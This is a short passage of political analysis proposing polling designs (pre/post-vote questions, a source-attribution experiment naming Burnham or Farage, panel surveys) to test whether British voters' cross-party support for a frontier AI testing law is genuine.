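Pollsters could separate the two explanations by asking each party's supporters the same question before and after a Commons vote on frontier AI. If Farage opposed a bill and his supporters then turned against it, the earlier agreement would have depended on the parties' silence. If they continued to support it, the agreement was probably real. Pollsters could get an answer sooner with an experiment that describes the same testing law to everyone, but tells some respondents that Burnham proposed it, others that Farage did, and the rest nothing about who proposed it.

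Questioning the same people each time would also help, because voters worried about AI might leave Labour for the Greens. That would widen the gap between the two parties' supporters even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.
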